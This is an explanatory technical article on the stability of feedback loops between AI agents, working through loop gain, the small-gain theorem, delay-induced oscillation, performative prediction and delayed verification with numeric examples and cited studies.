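# Stability analysis of feedback loops between AI agents

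## What a feedback loop between agents is, and what makes it stable

A feedback loop between AI agents exists when an agent's output returns to it as input, either directly or through other agents. An AI agent is a program that observes something, chooses an action and carries it out without a person approving each step. Most recent ones run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. Two shops' pricing programs that track each other's prices form a feedback loop, as do two chatbots in conversation. Stability analysis is a method for determining whether a loop, once disturbed, settles, swings back and forth, or moves further and further from where it started. It comes from control theory, the mathematics of self-regulating systems.

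In a hypothetical example, a drafting agent writes a briefing, a reviewing agent returns comments, and the drafting agent uses them to rewrite the briefing from scratch. The reviewing agent returns one comment for every 50 words. The drafting agent writes 500 words plus 25 for every comment on the last draft, since a comment usually asks for something to be explained. A 1,000-word draft therefore draws 20 comments, which lead to another 1,000-word draft, so the exchange can repeat indefinitely. Control theorists call a state that repeats in this way a fixed point. The 1,000-word length depends on both agents' rules, so inspecting either agent alone would not reveal it.

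The state of the loop is everything about the present that affects what happens next. In this example, that is just the length of the latest draft or the number of comments on it. For a real LLM agent, the state is far larger. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) counts the whole context window (all the text the model can read at once) as part of the state, along with any memory that persists between steps. An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does given what it observes. An LLM agent's policy is partly random because the model samples its output. The policy depends on both the model and the harness, which is the surrounding software that assembles what the model reads and updates the state afterwards. The same model can therefore behave differently in a loop when it runs in a different harness.

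A coupling is any channel through which one agent's output becomes another's input. Agents can be coupled by passing drafts and comments to each other, or by sharing a resource such as a calendar or a pool of computing time. The interface is the designed part of a coupling, such as a message format, a rate limit, a queue, a permission check, or a shared record. A limit of 30 comments per draft would be part of the interface.

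### One trip round the loop

Suppose that one draft happens to come out at 1,100 words. Write x for the number of words above 1,000, y for the number of comments above 20, and t for the count of steps. The pair then follows two equations:

x(t+1) = a·y(t)

y(t+1) = b·x(t)

Here b is 0.02 comments per word and a is 25 words per comment. Putting one equation into the other gives x(t+2) = ab·x(t). Each round trip, from draft to comments to draft, multiplies the deviation by ab, which is 0.5. The units cancel, so it makes no difference that one agent deals in words and the other in comments. This signed factor is the loop gain. (If both agents act at every step instead of taking turns, two such sequences run interleaved, and the same factor governs both.)

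Changing only the drafting agent's rule, with its constant adjusted so that the fixed point stays at 1,000 words, produces four kinds of behaviour.

| Effect of one more comment (a) | Loop gain (ab) | Draft length on successive round trips | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 words longer | 0.5 | 1,100; 1,050; 1,025; 1,013; 1,006 | decays |
| 60 words longer | 1.2 | 1,100; 1,120; 1,144; 1,173; 1,207 | runs away |
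| 25 words shorter | −0.5 | 1,100; 950; 1,025; 988; 1,006 | alternates and decays |
| 60 words shorter | −1.2 | 1,100; 880; 1,144; 827; 1,207 | alternates and grows |

After ten trips, an initial excess of 100 words shrinks to about a tenth of a word at a gain of 0.5 and grows to 619 words at a gain of 1.2. All four loops have the same fixed point, so an engineer can't tell from the existence of a fixed point whether the loop will return to it. A fixed point is stable if the loop returns to it after a small disturbance, which in this model happens exactly when ab is between −1 and 1.

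When the gain is above zero, feedback is positive, and a deviation comes back with the same sign and reinforces itself. When the gain is below zero, feedback is negative, and the deviation comes back with the opposite sign, so the loop corrects or overcorrects it. If each of two agents does less when the other does more, ab is above zero and the feedback is positive. The sign alone does not determine whether a loop is stable. In the table, the first loop has positive feedback and settles, while the last has negative feedback and diverges. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies the cybernetics of the 1940s to AI agents, gives the usual account, which is fine as a rule of thumb, that negative feedback suppresses deviations and positive feedback amplifies them towards a new equilibrium or instability. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) warns that negative feedback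 does not guarantee stability even in linear systems, and asks whether the loop converges to a desirable state instead of classifying it by sign.

Loop gain is a property of the whole circuit and is easy to confuse with correction strength, β, which is the share of an observed error that one agent tries to remove in one step. An agent that observes an excess of 100 and takes away 50 has a β of 0.5. If only one agent acts on the quantity, and its action takes full effect before it looks again, each step multiplies the error by 1 − β, which is the loop gain. So β = 1 removes the error in one step, β = 1.5 gives a loop gain of −0.5, and β = 2.2 gives −1.2. But the loop gain also depends on what lies outside the agent. If a faulty queue delivers every instruction twice, an agent with a β of 0.8 produces a loop gain of 1 − 1.6, or −0.6, and overshoots even though it tries to remove only 80 per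 cent of the error. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* writes a regulator's action as K times the gap between target and output and calls K the controller gain, which, like β, describes only the regulator.

### Curved policies, memory and larger groups

Few real policies are linear. Suppose the length of the drafting agent's draft rises with the square root of the number of comments, so that 20 comments produce 1,000 words and 80 produce 2,000. Near the fixed point the curve is almost straight, with a slope of 25 words per comment, and the loop gain is again 25 × 0.02 = 0.5. Replacing a curve by its slope at the fixed point is called linearisation. From a draft of 1,100 words, the linear model predicts 1,050 words on the next trip, and the curved rule gives 1,049. From 2,000 words, the linear model predicts 1,500 and the curved rule gives 1,414. The approximation is reliable near the fixed point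 and gets worse farther from it.

Nobody has the curve for language models, so an experimenter has to find the fixed point and the slopes by observation, and could easily fit a linear recurrence to a conversation without establishing either. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) uses such a recurrence for groups of LLM agents. It states that the recurrence can be read as a local model of a nonlinear LLM loop only if an equilibrium and a Jacobian (the table of all the slopes) have been identified independently, and that its own synthetic comparison does not supply them. Because outputs are sampled, two runs with the same setup can also diverge without any disturbance. The rate at which they do, called the stochastic floor, limits how small an effect an experiment can detect.

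With more than two agents, there are many paths round the group, and the single product ab no longer covers them. A matrix replaces it, a square table whose entries give the effect of each agent's deviation on each agent's next one. The matrix only scales certain patterns of deviation, and the scaling factors are its eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue in absolute size is the spectral radius, and small deviations die out if it is below one. For the drafting pair, the two eigenvalues are the positive and negative square roots of ab, so this test is equivalent to the earlier one. The stability margin is how much the gain or the delay (the time between a state and the action taken in response) can increase before the loop stops settling. At 25 words per comment, for example, the drafting agent's response could double before that happened. Damping is anything that makes deviations shrink faster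 from one trip round the loop to the next.

Eigenvalues are also needed when agents have memory. Suppose each of two agents keeps 0.6 of its own last deviation, perhaps because it rereads its earlier work, and adds 0.5 of the other's. If both agents start 100 above the fixed point, each moves to 60 + 50 = 110, and their deviations keep growing by 10% a step, even though the product of the two cross-influences is only 0.25. The eigenvalues are 1.1 and 0.1, and the loop is unstable because the larger one exceeds 1.

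The small product is misleading because the agents have memory. If one agent's deviation stays at 100, the other's builds up over many steps to 125, a gain of 1.25 per agent and about 1.56 for the loop. If the first agent's deviation instead flips between +100 and −100 at every step, the other's swings between only about +31 and −31, because each new input largely cancels what remains of the last one, and the loop gain falls to about 0.1. The gain of a loop with memory therefore depends on how fast the signal varies, and this pair is unstable for slow drifts but smooths out rapid jitter.

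Control theory has many other tools. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (September 2026) surveys several for systems that contain a language model. Its basic formulation treats the model's error as an exogenous disturbance, meaning one that comes from outside the system. This is convenient because a stable system stays within bounds when the disturbance is bounded, and it suits a model that advises a machine. But when one model's error causes the next model's error, the error is part of the loop, and the analysis has to determine its size rather than assume a bound. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) also starts from agents embedded in a control loop, and leaves fuller stability guarantees and the extension to several agents for later work.

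### Why growth stops

The linear model with a gain of 1.2 predicts briefings of a million words. Real loops hit limits well before that, because budgets run out, prices cannot fall below zero, and a model can write only so much in one output. Suppose the interface in the example keeps drafts between 500 and 4,000 words. With a gain of 1.2, a draft that starts 100 words too long reaches 4,000 on the nineteenth round trip and stays there. The 80 comments it draws would lengthen the next draft to 4,600 words, but the limit cuts it back to 4,000 every time, which is called saturation. A draft that starts 100 words too short reaches 500 on the ninth trip and also stays there. Each limit is an attractor, a state towards which the loop moves from many starting points, and a chance deviation of a few words decides which one the pair ends up in. An observer who arrived late would see a steady loop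 and might not realise that the drafts were the wrong length.

With a gain of −1.2 and the same limits, the swings grow until the draft reaches the lower limit of 500 words on the ninth trip. That draft draws 10 comments, which lead to a draft of 1,600 words. The longer draft draws 32 comments, and the next draft is back at 500 words. The briefing then alternates between these two lengths with no outside push. A bounded oscillation that sustains itself in this way is called a limit cycle.

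Biologists and engineers have studied such cycles closely in pairs where one part excites and the other inhibits. *Competition, stability, and functionality in excitatory-inhibitory neural circuits* (2025) gives conditions for cycles in a model of two groups of nerve cells, one excitatory and one inhibitory. The input must place the fixed point where both groups are active, and the excitatory group's excitation of itself must exceed the inhibitory group's inhibition of itself plus the decay rates of both groups. Such cycles can be useful, since circuits that drive repeated movements depend on them.

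It is less clear whether loops of text behave like this. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the meaning of successive outputs as a path through a space of clusters and defines three regimes: contractive, where the path ends in one cluster; oscillatory, where it alternates among a few; and exploratory, where it never settles. Its experiments produced contractive and exploratory loops but no sustained oscillation. Because the prompts were designed for the study, this is weak evidence that text loops in general do not cycle.

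### Who has raised the question for AI

The fullest early statement comes from Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report of the Cooperative AI Foundation. They list "destabilising dynamics" among seven risk factors and argue that identifying the equilibria of a group of agents is not enough, because the group may never reach them. They propose treating the group as a non-linear dynamical system, in which the agents' strategies are themselves variables if the agents learn. One of their examples is Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Under modest conditions a single learner converges on the best policy, but several learners using the same rule can cycle forever. Another example is the 2010 flash crash on US stock markets. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie current agents, come up mainly in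 a footnote about a demonstration in which GPT-4(V) and the image generator DALL-E 3, placed in a loop, gave stable or unstable outputs depending on the first input. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that work on these dynamics had mostly dealt with small, abstract games and simple learning algorithms. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the publication in February 2025, adds that most of the dynamics it describes had not yet emerged.

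*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, also names feedback loops in its entry on multi-agent systems. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) wrote *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* for organisations that control all their own agents. Their central claim is that agents that are safe individually may still be unsafe together, and they describe six ways a group of agents can fail. One of these, conformity bias, is positive feedback, because the pressure on the remaining agents to agree with a claim grows as more agents agree with it and as they do so more confidently. They illustrate the six failures with hypothetical company cases.

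*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS in Berlin, works through two constructed scenarios, a smart electricity grid and a welfare administration. It holds that feedback is necessary for emergent behaviour but does not guarantee it. It also adopts an older taxonomy in which a system is usually stable when both reinforcing and inhibiting signals pass between it and its parts, and unstable when only one kind does. The taxonomy may be useful for sorting scenarios, but it fails as a test of stability because it leaves out the size of the gain. The drafting pair has only reinforcing feedback at a gain of 0.5 and only inhibiting feedback at −0.5, yet it settles in both cases.

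The Australian government published the most recent of these reports, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), on 10 August 2026. The report identifies "substrate coupling", where agents affect each other through a shared environment or because one agent's output is another's input, as a source of destabilising dynamics. Its example is again hypothetical. Shopping agents all switch to the cheapest seller, the seller raises its price in response to the demand, and the agents all move on to the next seller.

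All these reports mainly classify where a loop might form and what it might do, and none gives a loop gain for any deployed pair of agents. The 2026 report does offer some evidence on how often such loops could arise, from consultations with firms in insurance, finance, online marketplaces and other fields. Agents designed to coordinate with each other were still rare in mid-2026. Where firms did combine agents in tightly controlled services, one agent typically handed a task to the next and did not get it back, so there was no loop to become unstable. The exceptions included assistants working for different people in the same organisation, which could interact through shared documents, calendars and code even though nobody had set these up to connect them.

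## Loop gain: how two well-behaved agents make an unstable pair

In the spring of 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) followed the two listings and traced the prices to two automatic rules. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

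The product of the two multipliers is 1.2684, so both prices rose by about 27 per cent each round and doubled every 2.9 rounds. Applied to the first price Eisen saw, the two rules reproduce the later prices very closely.

| Rounds after first sighting | profnath (computed) | bordeebook (computed) | bordeebook (observed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,730,046 (observed) | $2,198,177 | – |
| 1 | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 | – |
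| 2 | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 | $3,536,675.57 |
| 10 | $18,651,735 | $23,698,690 | $23,698,655.93 |

Rounding in the multipliers is enough to explain the gaps of a few dollars. Nobody recorded the starting price, but from $135 it would have taken about 51 rounds to reach the peak, or roughly seven weeks at one round a day. The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's program followed it down to $134.97. UPI (2011) reported Eisen's guess that someone at Amazon had intervened manually. If both programs had then continued as before, the price would have started climbing again.

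Each rule produces a stable price if the rival's price is fixed. If the rival charges $100, profnath's program posts $99.83 and bordeebook's posts $127.06, and both stay there. Both rules make some commercial sense. Profnath's slightly undercuts the rival. Eisen's preferred explanation for bordeebook's is that the seller did not own the book and needed a margin because it would have had to buy a copy elsewhere to fill an order. Neither program checked for absurd prices, but such a check would only have capped the spiral. It is not obvious which of the two rules to blame for the spiral itself.

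This pair's prices could hold steady only at zero, and from any starting point above zero they move away from it. Two copies of profnath's program would form a loop that is stable in the technical sense, though neither seller would want it. Their loop gain would be 0.9983 squared, or 0.9966, and both prices would halve about every 204 rounds until the book was free.

### The small-gain theorem

George Zames, a control theorist, proved the general version of this calculation in 1966, in *On the Input-Output Stability of Time-Varying Nonlinear Feedback Systems*. His result, the small-gain theorem, applies to systems with memory, curved responses and rules that change over time. It uses "gain" in a slightly different sense from the signed loop gain. The gain g of a single system is the largest factor by which it can magnify any input, where the size of a signal, written ‖·‖, takes in its whole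 course over time. Two systems that are each stable alone form a stable loop if

g₁g₂ < 1

The proof is short. Write e₁ and e₂ for what each system receives, and u₁ and u₂ for the disturbances that enter from outside. Each system receives its own disturbance plus the other's output, so

‖e₁‖ ≤ ‖u₁‖ + g₂‖e₂‖

‖e₂‖ ≤ ‖u₂‖ + g₁‖e₁‖

Putting the second line into the first and collecting terms gives

(1 − g₁g₂)‖e₁‖ ≤ ‖u₁‖ + g₂‖u₂‖

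If g₁g₂ is below one, both sides can be divided by the bracket, and e₁ is then at most (‖u₁‖ + g₂‖u₂‖)/(1 − g₁g₂). Bounded disturbances can only produce bounded signals. If g₁g₂ is one or more, the left side is zero or negative and the inequality puts no limit on e₁. (A full proof applies the argument up to each finite time first, so as not to assume that e₁ is finite.)

A loop can pass the stability test and still be far too sensitive to use, because the effects of a single disturbance add up as it goes round the loop. At a loop gain of 0.5, a disturbance of 100 adds up to at most 200. At 0.9 the total can reach 1,000, and at 0.99 it can reach 10,000.

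The proof requires only a bound on how strongly each system reacts, so it is useful for programs that nobody can fully inspect. Ponomarev (2026), in *Compositional Small-Gain and Small-Phase Stability Analysis*, describes how such bounds combine in linear systems: the gain of systems in series is at most the product of their gains, and the gain of systems in parallel is at most the sum. An engineer can therefore check a loop of five agents by multiplying their five gain bounds. Under the theorem, profnath's program left little room, since its multiplier of 0.9983 made it safe only with partners whose multiplier was below 1.0017.

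The test is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that fails it may still be stable. Take a scheduling agent that keeps half of its last deviation and subtracts the figure a monitoring agent reports. The monitoring agent reports the current deviation, so its gain is 1. The scheduling agent's gain is 2, because a steady report of 100 would push its deviation towards −200. The product is 2, so the pair fails the test. But with the loop closed, a deviation of 100 becomes 50 − 100 = −50, then 25, then −12.5, and continues to shrink towards zero.

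Now suppose the scheduling agent has a sign error and adds the reported figure. Both gains are the same as before, but a deviation of 100 now grows to 150 and then 225. The theorem uses only the sizes of the gains, so it guarantees stability for neither the correct version nor the faulty one. Telling them apart requires information about sign or timing.

One way to supply this is the small-phase condition, which is based on how far a system's response lags behind its input. In the combined test that Ponomarev builds on, a loop of two stable linear systems is stable if, at every frequency, either the product of the gains is below one or the combined phase shift stays below half a cycle, where a correction pushes in the wrong direction. The correct scheduling loop passes a test of this kind because its gain is high only for slow signals, which it follows with a modest lag. For a signal that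 flips at every step, its gain is only two-thirds.

### Best responses in markets

Few sellers multiply a rival's price by a constant. More often, an agent chooses the action that serves it best given what the others last did, a choice game theorists call a best response. Near a fixed point, the slopes of the best responses take the place of the multipliers.

The classic case is the cobweb model, which economists have used since the 1930s to explain swings in farm prices. Farmers have to decide how much to plant before they know what the crop will fetch, so they go by last season's price. Suppose that for every extra dollar they bring 60 more tonnes to market the next season, and that buyers take 100 more tonnes for every dollar off the price. A price $10 above equilibrium then brings in 600 extra tonnes, which sell only at $6 below equilibrium. The low price cuts the next crop by 360 tonnes,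 and the price rises to $3.60 above. The loop gain is −60/100, and the swings fade. If the farmers add 120 tonnes per dollar, the gain is −1.2 and the swings grow. Stability depends only on the ratio of the two slopes. (The path traced on a supply-and-demand diagram looks like a cobweb, hence the name.)

Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2012), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, found dynamics similar to the cobweb in electricity markets that pass wholesale prices directly to consumers. The grid operator has to post a price for the next interval before it knows the demand. In the simplest version of the model, it assumes that demand will be the same as in the last interval and sets the price at the cost of producing the last unit needed to meet it. Consumers, or devices acting for them, choose how much to use at that price, and the operator uses the resulting demand as its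 next forecast.

Economists measure responsiveness as elasticity, the percentage change in quantity for a 1 per cent change in price. Suppose demand has an elasticity of 0.3 and supply 0.5. A price that is 1 per cent too high cuts consumption by 0.3 per cent, and the operator's next price is then 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 per cent too low, so the loop gain is −0.6. The numerator is the elasticity of demand, whereas in the farmers' model it is the elasticity of supply, because here buyers' response to the price determines the quantity, and producers' costs at that quantity determine the next price. Making consumers more responsive, as smart meters and home batteries are meant to do, therefore pushes the market towards instability.

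Roozbehani and colleagues define θ* as the largest value of this ratio over all prices, and prove that the market is stable if θ* is below one. In the preprint of the same title, Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011) also state, without proof, that a disturbance in demand is amplified by at most 1/(1 − θ*) in supply. This is the factor from the small-gain argument, with θ* as the loop gain.

The preprint then describes the market as unstable once θ* exceeds one. The 2012 version is more careful and claims only that no meaningful bound on volatility is then available. A worked example in both versions supports the careful wording. Some consumers respond to price, and the rest use a fixed amount u at any price. θ* is 2 in every case listed, yet the market is stable when u is 0.3 or 0.5. Linearising the example at its fixed point gives loop gains of about −0.86 and −0.46 for those values. The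 ratio gets close to 2 only at prices near zero, where this market does not operate. The loop gain is exactly −1 when u is 0.25, and the simulated market no longer settles when u is smaller.

Other simulations covered 24 hours, with a new price every five minutes. In a market where about 70 per cent of average demand was fixed regardless of price, feedback made demand 2.33 times as volatile from one interval to the next. In a second market, with steeper costs and far less fixed demand, prices were 51 times as volatile. The cost curves were invented, and Roozbehani and colleagues call for experiments and tests on actual market data.

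The instability starts with an operator who expects the last five minutes to repeat, but a better forecast only partly fixes it. When the simulated operator forecast from a weighted sum of several past intervals, small disturbances could die out with θ* as high as about 3, but the market did not settle from every starting point once θ* was above about 1.05. Consumers may not stabilize the market either, because those who can change their consumption instantly lose little from volatile prices, and owners of storage profit from them by buying low and selling high.

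### Models that change their own training data

Retraining creates a similar loop. If a bank scores loan applicants with a statistical model, applicants will change their behaviour to score better, so the data for the next model depend on the last one. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named this *Performative Prediction* and asked when a model repeatedly retrained on data it has influenced will stop changing.

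Their condition has three constants. The first, ε, is the sensitivity of the data: moving the model's parameters by one unit shifts the distribution of the data by at most ε. The second is the smoothness of the loss, the function that training minimises. Perdomo and colleagues call it β, but since β already stands for correction strength here, it will be L. A shift of one unit in the data changes the slope of the loss by at most L. The third, γ, is the least curvature of the loss, so that a change of one unit in the slope moves the best parameters by at most 1/γ. Repeated retraining converges if

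εL/γ < 1

A change in the model moves the data by up to ε times as much, the data tilt the loss by up to L times that, and the lowest point of the loss moves by up to 1/γ times the tilt. These three steps make up one trip round the loop, so the product of the three factors, εL/γ, bounds the size of the loop gain. If the bound is 0.5, each retraining at least halves the distance to the final model. As in the small-gain theorem, the bound ignores signs, so retraining may well converge even when the condition εL/γ < 1 fails. But Perdomo and colleagues showed that no weaker condition on the same three constants would guarantee convergence, since some problems with εL/γ at or above one never converge.

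They also simulated the bank, using real credit data and applicants who adjusted some of their features in response to the model. The model settled within a few rounds of retraining when sensitivity was low and diverged when it was high. When retraining settles, the resulting model is the best one for the data it produces. Another model might produce better data and have a lower loss, but there is no reason to expect repeated retraining to find it.

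The constants come from simple models with a well-behaved loss. The loss of a large neural network has no positive lower bound on its curvature, so nobody can calculate εL/γ for a language model to determine whether retraining it on data it has influenced is safe.

### Several learners at once

Two learners can each pass this test and still form an unstable pair. Suppose two companies publish automatic house valuations, and each regularly retrains its model to match recent sale prices. Buyers and sellers are influenced by both valuations, so every extra £1,000 on either one raises sale prices by £600. If only one company retrains, an error of £10,000 shrinks to £6,000 and then to £3,600. If both retrain and both start £10,000 too high, sale prices come out £12,000 too high. Both companies then retrain on those prices, and the next sale prices are £14,400 too high. The loop gain is 0.6 for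 each company alone but 1.2 for an error they share. An engineer who tested one company's model while the other's was held fixed would find nothing wrong. Equal errors in opposite directions cancel out in the sale prices and disappear at the next retraining.

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition for any number of learners. Each learner has its own version of εL/γ, with its sensitivity measured against changes in all the models together, and repeated retraining converges if the squares of these ratios add up to less than one. In the housing example each ratio is below one, at about 0.85, but the squares add up to 1.44, so the condition is not met. The square root of 1.44 is 1.2, which equals the loop gain (and, here, the spectral radius). The condition gets harder to meet with every added learner. Ten learners with equal ratios would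 each need a ratio below about 0.32.

Slower updating is the natural remedy, but whether it works depends on the sign of the feedback. Suppose three navigation services forecast the delay on a road. Drivers avoid a road with a bad forecast, so each extra minute in any one forecast reduces the real delay by half a minute. If all three forecasts are 10 minutes too high, the real delay is 15 minutes below its equilibrium. If the services then adopt that delay as their new forecast, their forecasts are 15 minutes too low, which is a loop gain of −1.5. If each service instead closes only half the gap between its forecast and the outcome (a correction strength of 0.5), the new forecasts are only 2.5 minutes too low. The loop gain is then −0.25, and the loop is stable.

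It does not do the same for the valuation companies. When both companies' valuations are £10,000 too high and prices are £12,000 too high, closing half the gap makes the valuations £11,000 too high. Any correction strength above zero moves them further from equilibrium, and a smaller one only slows the climb. To stop it, the companies would have to weaken the effect of their valuations on prices or train on something other than recent sales.

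Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied several learners that all try to predict the same outcome. They proved that with cautious learning rates, the group settles on an optimal solution under the conditions they give, but that as the rates rise, it can lose stability and eventually become chaotic. Chaotic here means that the predictions stay within bounds but never settle into a repeating pattern, and that two runs that start almost identically end up far apart, even though the rules contain no randomness. A linear loop cannot do this, because once it is unstable its deviations keep growing. Piliouras and Yu backed the proofs with simulations of simple learners. It is a separate question whether agents built on language models behave this way, and the stochastic floor would make that hard to determine from their outputs alone.

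## How delay turns correction into oscillation

In the loops described so far, each agent reacted to the other's latest output, but often an agent has only older information. A language model takes time to compute an answer, so the answer is based on data from before the model started. *Large Language Models in the Loop* points this out for models that set the parameters of a machine's controller. The controller then keeps those parameters until the next call, while the data behind them get older. Some of the delay comes from outside the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* defines "control lag" as the number of steps between detecting an anomaly and a corrective signal reaching the policy, and attributes it to the harness.

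### Correcting an error that has already changed

Suppose a buying agent places a shop's adverts and should keep spending at £1,000 a day, although the actual amount depends on how many people click. An accounting agent reports how far each day's spending was from the target. It has to wait for invoices, so its reports come two days late. The buying agent changes the next day's spending by a share β of the reported error and otherwise leaves spending where it is. If x(t) is the excess on day t and δ is the delay, then

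x(t+1) = x(t) − β·x(t−δ)

With no delay, each step multiplies the error by 1 − β, and spending settles at the target for any β between 0 and 2. Here the delay δ is 2 days, so when spending jumps to £100 above the target on day 0, it stays there until the first report arrives on day 2.

| Correction strength β | Excess in pounds on days 2 to 15 |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100, 60, 20, −20, −44, −52, −44, −26, −6, 12, 23, 25, 20, 11 |
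| 0.8 | 100, 20, −60, −140, −156, −108, 4, 129, 215, 212, 109, −63, −233, −320 |

At a strength of 0.4, the agent reads day 0's spending on day 2 and cuts £40. On day 3 it reads day 1's spending, which was still £100 too high, and cuts another £40. On day 4 it reads day 2's spending and cuts £40 again, though by then spending is only £20 above the target. It keeps cutting until day 7, when it first reads about a day with too little spending. Spending falls to £52 below the target, then rises to £25 above it, and the loop eventually settles.

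At a strength of 0.8, the agent subtracts £80 three times in response to a single £100 jump. Each swing is roughly 40 per cent larger than the last. Without the delay, the same strength would work very well, leaving £20 of the jump after one day and £4 after two.

The agent keeps cutting because its reports don't yet reflect its earlier cuts. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) describes the same effect in agents that run a mobile network, where stale measurements lead an agent to keep adjusting in one direction and overshoot. If the buying agent waited three days between changes (a dwell time), every report would reflect its last change, and a strength of 0.8 would be safe again.

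### The ceiling on correction strength

Somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8, the swings neither shrink nor grow. To find that strength, suppose that the loop follows a steady wave, x(t) = cos(θt), where θ is the angle by which the wave advances in one step. The wave changes from one step to the next by

x(t+1) − x(t) = −2·sin(θ/2)·sin(θ(t + ½))

and the recurrence requires this change to equal the correction, −β·cos(θ(t − δ)). The two can match at every step only if they have the same height and the same timing. The same height means that β = 2·sin(θ/2). A sine wave runs a quarter of a cycle behind a cosine wave, so the same timing means that δ + ½ steps make up a quarter of a cycle, or θ(δ + ½) = π/2. Together these give the ceiling:

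β = 2·sin(π/(4δ+2))

Faster waves are also possible, such as one that completes one and a quarter cycles in δ + ½ steps, but they need a stronger correction, so the slow wave appears first.

*The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0* (Matsunaga, 1999) credits this result to Levin and May (1976) and Kuruklis (1994), and writes it with a cosine that has the same value. Finding a steady wave doesn't prove that every weaker correction is stable and every stronger one unstable. The usual proof substitutes x(t) = zᵗ, which turns the recurrence into zᵟ⁺¹ − zᵟ + β = 0. The loop is stable if every solution z has an absolute value below 1. When β is very small, one solution lies just below 1 and the others lie near 0. As β rises, no solution reaches an absolute value of 1 before β reaches the ceiling. Matsunaga shows that any solution that reaches that value then moves outwards, so the loop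 can't become stable again at a higher β.

| Delay δ in steps | Ceiling on β | Steps per cycle at the ceiling | Largest β without overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 | 0.148 |
| 3 | 0.445 | 14 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.285 | 22 | 0.067 |

Except in the first row, the ceiling is close to 1.57/(δ + ½), so doubling a long delay roughly halves the strength that an agent can safely use. The last column applies to a loop that starts from a constant error. The error can decay without overshoot only if β = zᵟ(1 − z) for some z between 0 and 1, so β can be at most δᵟ/(δ+1)ᵟ⁺¹. Above that value the error crosses zero, but the loop still settles as long as β stays below the ceiling. With a five-step delay, a strength of 0.2 is well inside the stable range, yet an excess of 100 swings to −60 before it settles. Overshoot therefore shows that a correction is strong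 for its delay, but not whether the loop is unstable.

An agent built on a language model is unlikely to correct with the same strength each time. A theorem in *The asymptotic stability of difference equations* covers varying strengths. The deviation dies out if the strengths over any 2δ consecutive steps eventually add up to less than 7/4, provided the corrections don't fade away altogether. With a two-step delay, that allows an average strength of about 0.44 over four steps. This is stricter than the limit of 0.618 for a constant strength, but a loop that fails the test may still settle.

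### Itkin's model of late verification

Developers often add a checking agent to a group of language models to catch false claims. The other agents keep talking while the checker looks up evidence, so its corrections arrive late. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, asks whether this delay can destabilise the group. The preprint, by an independent researcher, is also titled *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief*. It appeared in June 2026, and a revision of 16 September corrected it in several places.

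In the model, each agent's belief about a claim is a number, and its error is the distance from the truth, with a sign. Some agents, the correctors, always hold the true value. The errors of all the others, the free agents, form a list e(t), which changes from one round to the next by

e(t+1) = (I − ηL)·e(t) − ηκ·e(t−δ) + ηg

The first term represents the debate. The matrix L records which agents listen to each other and to the correctors, η is how far an agent moves in one round, and I is the identity matrix. The second term represents verification, which pushes every free agent towards the truth with strength κ, in response to the error it had δ rounds earlier. The product ηκ is the correction strength β. The last term, ηg, is a constant push from faulty agents that keep repeating something false.

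Take two free agents that each move a fifth of the way towards each other and a fifth of the way towards one corrector in every round. If both are 100 too high, the debate alone brings both to 80. If one is 100 too high and the other 100 too low, it brings them to 40 and −40. Neither pattern turns into the other, so an engineer can study the shared error and the disagreement separately. Itkin shows that any number of free agents can be split up in this way, into patterns called modes, as long as influence is mutual (A weighs B's view as heavily as B weighs A's) and the verifier treats all of them alike. Leaving aside the constant push, each mode follows

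x(t+1) = a·x(t) − β·x(t−δ)

where a is the share of the deviation that the debate leaves in place, here 0.8 for the shared error and 0.4 for the disagreement. Kuruklis found the exact stability conditions for this form too, a result that Čermák, in *A note on asymptotic stability conditions for a three-term linear difference equation*, calls famous. For a delay of two rounds, the ceiling on β is (√(a² + 4) − a)/2, which gives 0.677 for the shared error and 0.820 for the disagreement. For delays of two rounds or more, the mode that the debate corrects most slowly has the lowest ceiling and sets the limit for the group. As a approaches one, that ceiling falls to the 0.618 of the simple recurrence.

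A verifier with a strength of 0.6 is therefore safe in this group at a delay of two rounds, but a strength of 0.7 would be too high. With a delay of three rounds, the ceiling on strength would drop to 0.529, so 0.6 would no longer be safe.

Making the verifier very weak avoids the oscillation but reduces accuracy. When the faulty agents push both free agents the same way, even a stable loop settles on a shared error, which a stronger verifier makes smaller. In this example, the two-round ceiling on verifier strength leaves at least 23 per cent of the error that would occur without a verifier, and the three-round ceiling leaves at least 27 per cent.

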